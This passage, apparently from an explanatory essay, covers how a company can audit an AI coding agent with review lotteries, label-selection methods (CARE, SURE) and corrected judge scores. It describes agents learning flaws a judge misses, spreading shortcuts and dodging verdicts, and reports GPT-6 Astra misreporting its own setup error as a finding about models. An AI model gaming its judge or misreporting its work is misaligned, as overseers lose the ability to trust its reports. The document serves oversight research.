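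Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery because public agencies need an estimate that is right on average, and nothing guarantees that a model's bias will stay small. They suggest that a model might help reduce the spread of the lottery's estimates. The coding company can use the doubly robust estimator to do this.

Random reviews also do less harm in software. In the IRS data, 53% of random audits found less than $200 in extra tax, which means a lot of trouble for people who had done little or nothing wrong. An unnecessary code review takes only an engineer's time. But the taxpayers in this study could not react to the new selection rule, whereas training can change an agent's work in response to whatever rule the company uses.

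### Asking for the labels that teach most

A verdict is most useful for training when it changes the update. If an engineer confirms a score that the reward model already got right, the agent learns nothing extra. Two methods from 2026 try to predict which verdicts would change the update.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops CARE for mathematics and logic problems. CARE starts from a common substitute for true answers, in which the model attempts each problem eight times and training treats its most common answer as correct. Training on these majority answers raises accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapses because rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the next majority more likely to be wrong too.

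The researchers measure how misleading a majority answer is by calculating the eight GRPO advantages twice, once with the majority answer and once with the true one. In one example, the majority vote selects 3, which two attempts gave, but the correct answer is 6, which one attempt gave.

| Attempt | Advantage with the majority answer | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two that answered 3 | 1.73 | −0.38 |
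| The one that answered 6 | −0.58 | 2.65 |
| Each of the other five | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.4, and the maximum for eight attempts is 5.7, so a label for this problem would change the update a lot.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so CARE has to predict the distance instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right from signs such as how much the attempts disagree. For most of the models, CARE accepts the majority answer on the quarter of problems where this classifier is most confident. A second classifier predicts the distance for the remaining problems, and CARE obtains true answers for those with the highest predicted distances, up to 20% of all problems. It discards the rest.

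The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers where the distance is actually largest (20%), majority answers for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
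| CARE (20% true answers) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE also did better than asking about the problems where the model seemed least certain. On logic puzzles, the largest model scored 91% with CARE and 11% with random labels.

Much of the gain seems to come from discarding doubtful majority answers. CARE beat even the method that knew the true distances but kept the majority answers for the other 80% of problems. The other selection methods also improved when they trained only on true answers. This suggests that the coding company may get better results by training on a few good verdicts alone than by mixing them with many unreliable scores. But discarding unjudged work can teach an agent to avoid verdicts, a risk that doesn't arise when every problem has a fixed answer.

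The second method, SURE, chooses which steps to label in a fixed record of past behaviour. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use the labels to train a reward model, which then fills in the missing rewards. They prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Labels can reduce only the part of this limit that depends on the reward model's uncertainty about situations the best policy would visit. SURE therefore gives each unlabelled step the score

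reachability × σ² / (1 + σ²)

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about that step. *Reachability* is high if the current policy tends to go from there to situations it values highly. In a maze, SURE asks about uncertain places that lie on a promising route to the goal, and ignores equally uncertain dead ends.

The tests of SURE covered three navigation tasks and a simulated running robot. In the largest maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of the data to reach 95% of the performance possible with all the data labelled. The best alternative needed 0.64%, and random labelling needed 2.88%. For the running robot, the figures were 0.71%, 2.49% and 7.06%. The alternatives included choosing what to label by uncertainty alone and by reachability alone.

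Both methods leave some cases with no chance of review. CARE never requests review of the majority answers it treats as reliable, and its classifiers learn only from the labels it requests, as in the alert-feedback loop. If the model is confidently wrong about one kind of problem, CARE may keep rewarding the mistake. SURE first labels 64 randomly chosen steps, then only the 64 highest-scoring steps in each round. The reachability score includes a term that keeps SURE from relying entirely on the current policy's values, but low-scoring steps still have no chance of selection in that round.

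These gaps matter less in the experiments, where labels are immediate and correct and the researchers can test the final policy directly. But a company that chose all its reviews this way could not use them to estimate its agent's overall flaw rate. To do that, it could reserve a few labels for cases chosen at random. CARE processes 64 problems at a time and asks for about 13 labels, so using two of those on problems drawn at random from all 64 would provide 200 random labels every 100 batches.

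### Correcting a cheap score

Engineers can't read the other 9,000 tasks, but the company can score them all with a cheap stand-in for the human verdict. This could be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or an early signal such as whether users keep an edit for a day. These scores arrive quickly, but they may be wrong in the same direction every time.

A random audit can measure the average error. If F is the engineer's verdict, with 1 for a flaw, and S is the stand-in's score for the same task, then

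estimated flaw rate = average S over all tasks + average (F − S) over audited tasks

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. When every task has the same chance of an audit, it is the same as the doubly robust estimator.

Suppose 14% of a month's tasks are flawed, and an automated judge catches half of the flawed tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It flags 8.7% of all tasks. Engineers then audit 200 random tasks and find 28 flawed, while the judge flagged only 17 of the 200. The difference of 11 is 5.5% of the audited tasks, so the corrected estimate is 8.7% + 5.5% = 14.2%.

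This estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 200 audits alone. With a judge that caught 90% of flaws, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, and 200 audits would be as informative as nearly 800 without a judge. A very poor judge can make the estimate noisier than one from the audits alone, unless the company gives the judge's scores less weight.

The correction applies to the average, so individual scores can still be wrong. If the judge misses most flaws in database changes, the audits will correct the estimate of the overall flaw rate, but training will still reward the faulty changes. Correcting the scores separately for each of ten kinds of task would leave only 20 audits per kind, with a standard error of about 6 points. The correction also treats engineers' verdicts as the truth, so any mistakes they tend to make will bias the estimate.

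### When the correction expires

The correction is valid only while the average difference between verdicts and scores stays the same, and training can change that difference even if the judge doesn't change.

Suppose the company trains two new versions of its agent. Version A produces half as many flaws as before. Version B produces just as many as before, but they are harder for the judge to spot.

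| | True flaw rate | Flagged by the judge | Estimate with the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 14% | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| Version A | 7% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Version B | 14% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

Even a real improvement in the agent can make the correction out of date. The judge misses half of all flaws, so an agent with fewer flaws needs a smaller correction. The old correction therefore makes the estimate of version A's flaws too high, and the company would choose version B, which produces twice as many flaws.

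The company should run new audits for each version it wants to compare, especially if the judge's scores were part of the reward. If it updates the agent every few hours, it will have to combine audits of several versions and assume that the agent changes slowly. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as Deng proved for payment audits.

A benchmark score is also a stand-in for human judgment, and its error can differ greatly between models. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when people graded both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A correction based on either model's results would have been off by about 17 points for the other.

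The index and the graders also disagreed in October. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but the graders gave both models 65% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That round had only 11 tasks, so differences between models are uncertain.

The score is the percentage of requirements the work meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that work scoring 65% would still need revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the final write-up could easily have accepted that finding.

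### A pipeline for the coding company

The company could combine these methods in a monthly routine. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes, so 1,000 reviews take about 333 hours. The other figures below are also illustrative.

| Step | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Choose reviews by lottery and log each task's probability | Very little storage, but engineers no longer choose which reviews count towards the estimate |
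| Keep a minimum review probability of 2% | 60 hours on routine tasks, and 72 fewer flaws caught than by reviewing only risky tasks |
| Store the dates of each task and verdict, the agent version and its token probabilities | About 2 GB, with 50,000 tokens per task |
| Give every task a provisional score | $2,000, at 20 cents per task |
| Correct rewards when verdicts arrive | Up to 1,000 more episodes to train on, or 10% |
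| Test each version on work at least eight weeks old | Two months' wait, and about 17 hours to finish overdue reviews |

A program chooses tasks for review by lottery, giving each risky task an 82% chance and each routine task a 2% chance. This produces 820 reviews of risky tasks and 180 of routine ones, for a total of 1,000. These reviews find about 428 flaws, and the estimated flaw rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Engineers can still review any task that worries them, but those verdicts count toward the estimate only if the lottery also chose the task.

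The company records the dates on which the agent finished each task, an engineer accepted the review and the verdict arrived. It also records declined reviews, so that it can tell a late verdict from one that will never come.

Suppose the agent finishes a routine change on 3 March. The judge gives the change a 10% chance of having a flaw, so the agent earns a provisional reward of 0.9, and the company trains on that reward the same week. On 31 March, an engineer finds a flaw. With the weight capped at 10, the corrected reward is 0.9 − 10 × 0.9 = −8.1, instead of the −44.1 that the full weight of 50 would give.

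A second update then applies the difference of −9. If the agent has changed too much for importance ratios to be reliable, the company uses the verdict only to retrain the judge.

When capped at 10 instead of 50, the weight corrects only a fifth of the judge's average error on routine tasks. The company has to correct the rest by retraining the judge, but the lottery finds only about 18 routine flaws a month, so the judge will improve slowly on these tasks.

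**Testing.** The company groups tasks by the date the agent finished them, because grouping them by verdict date would favour work that is quick to judge. Suppose 95% of verdicts have arrived after eight weeks and 50 are still missing. The estimated share of sound work would be 5 points higher if all 50 were sound than if all 50 were flawed, so it is well worth spending 17 hours to finish those reviews.

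The company can use the same verdicts for training and testing, because training on finished work can't change how good that work was. It can keep the judge's predictions independent of the verdicts that correct them by training two copies of the judge, each on a different half of the verdicts, and using each copy to score the work from the half it wasn't trained on.

If the company releases a new version every four weeks, its test results will be about two versions behind. Until newer results arrive, it can use the judge's scores with the latest correction, as long as it treats them as provisional.

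The random reviews can also show where to look more closely. Suppose reviewers check 60 of the 3,000 routine database changes each month, and the number of flaws they find rises from 3 to 9. The increase could be chance, or a shortcut could be spreading. Reviewing 2% of tasks may be enough to notice a shortcut, but under the deterrence condition it would discourage the shortcut only if the penalty were more than 50 times the gain.

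Raising the rate for database changes to 10% would reduce that to 10 times, if verdicts arrive promptly and reviewers catch the shortcut. It would also move 240 reviews from risky tasks to database changes. At current flaw rates, reviewers would find about 36 flaws in those 240 reviews instead of 120. The company would therefore let 84 more flaws through that month to find out whether the problem is real and to keep it from spreading.
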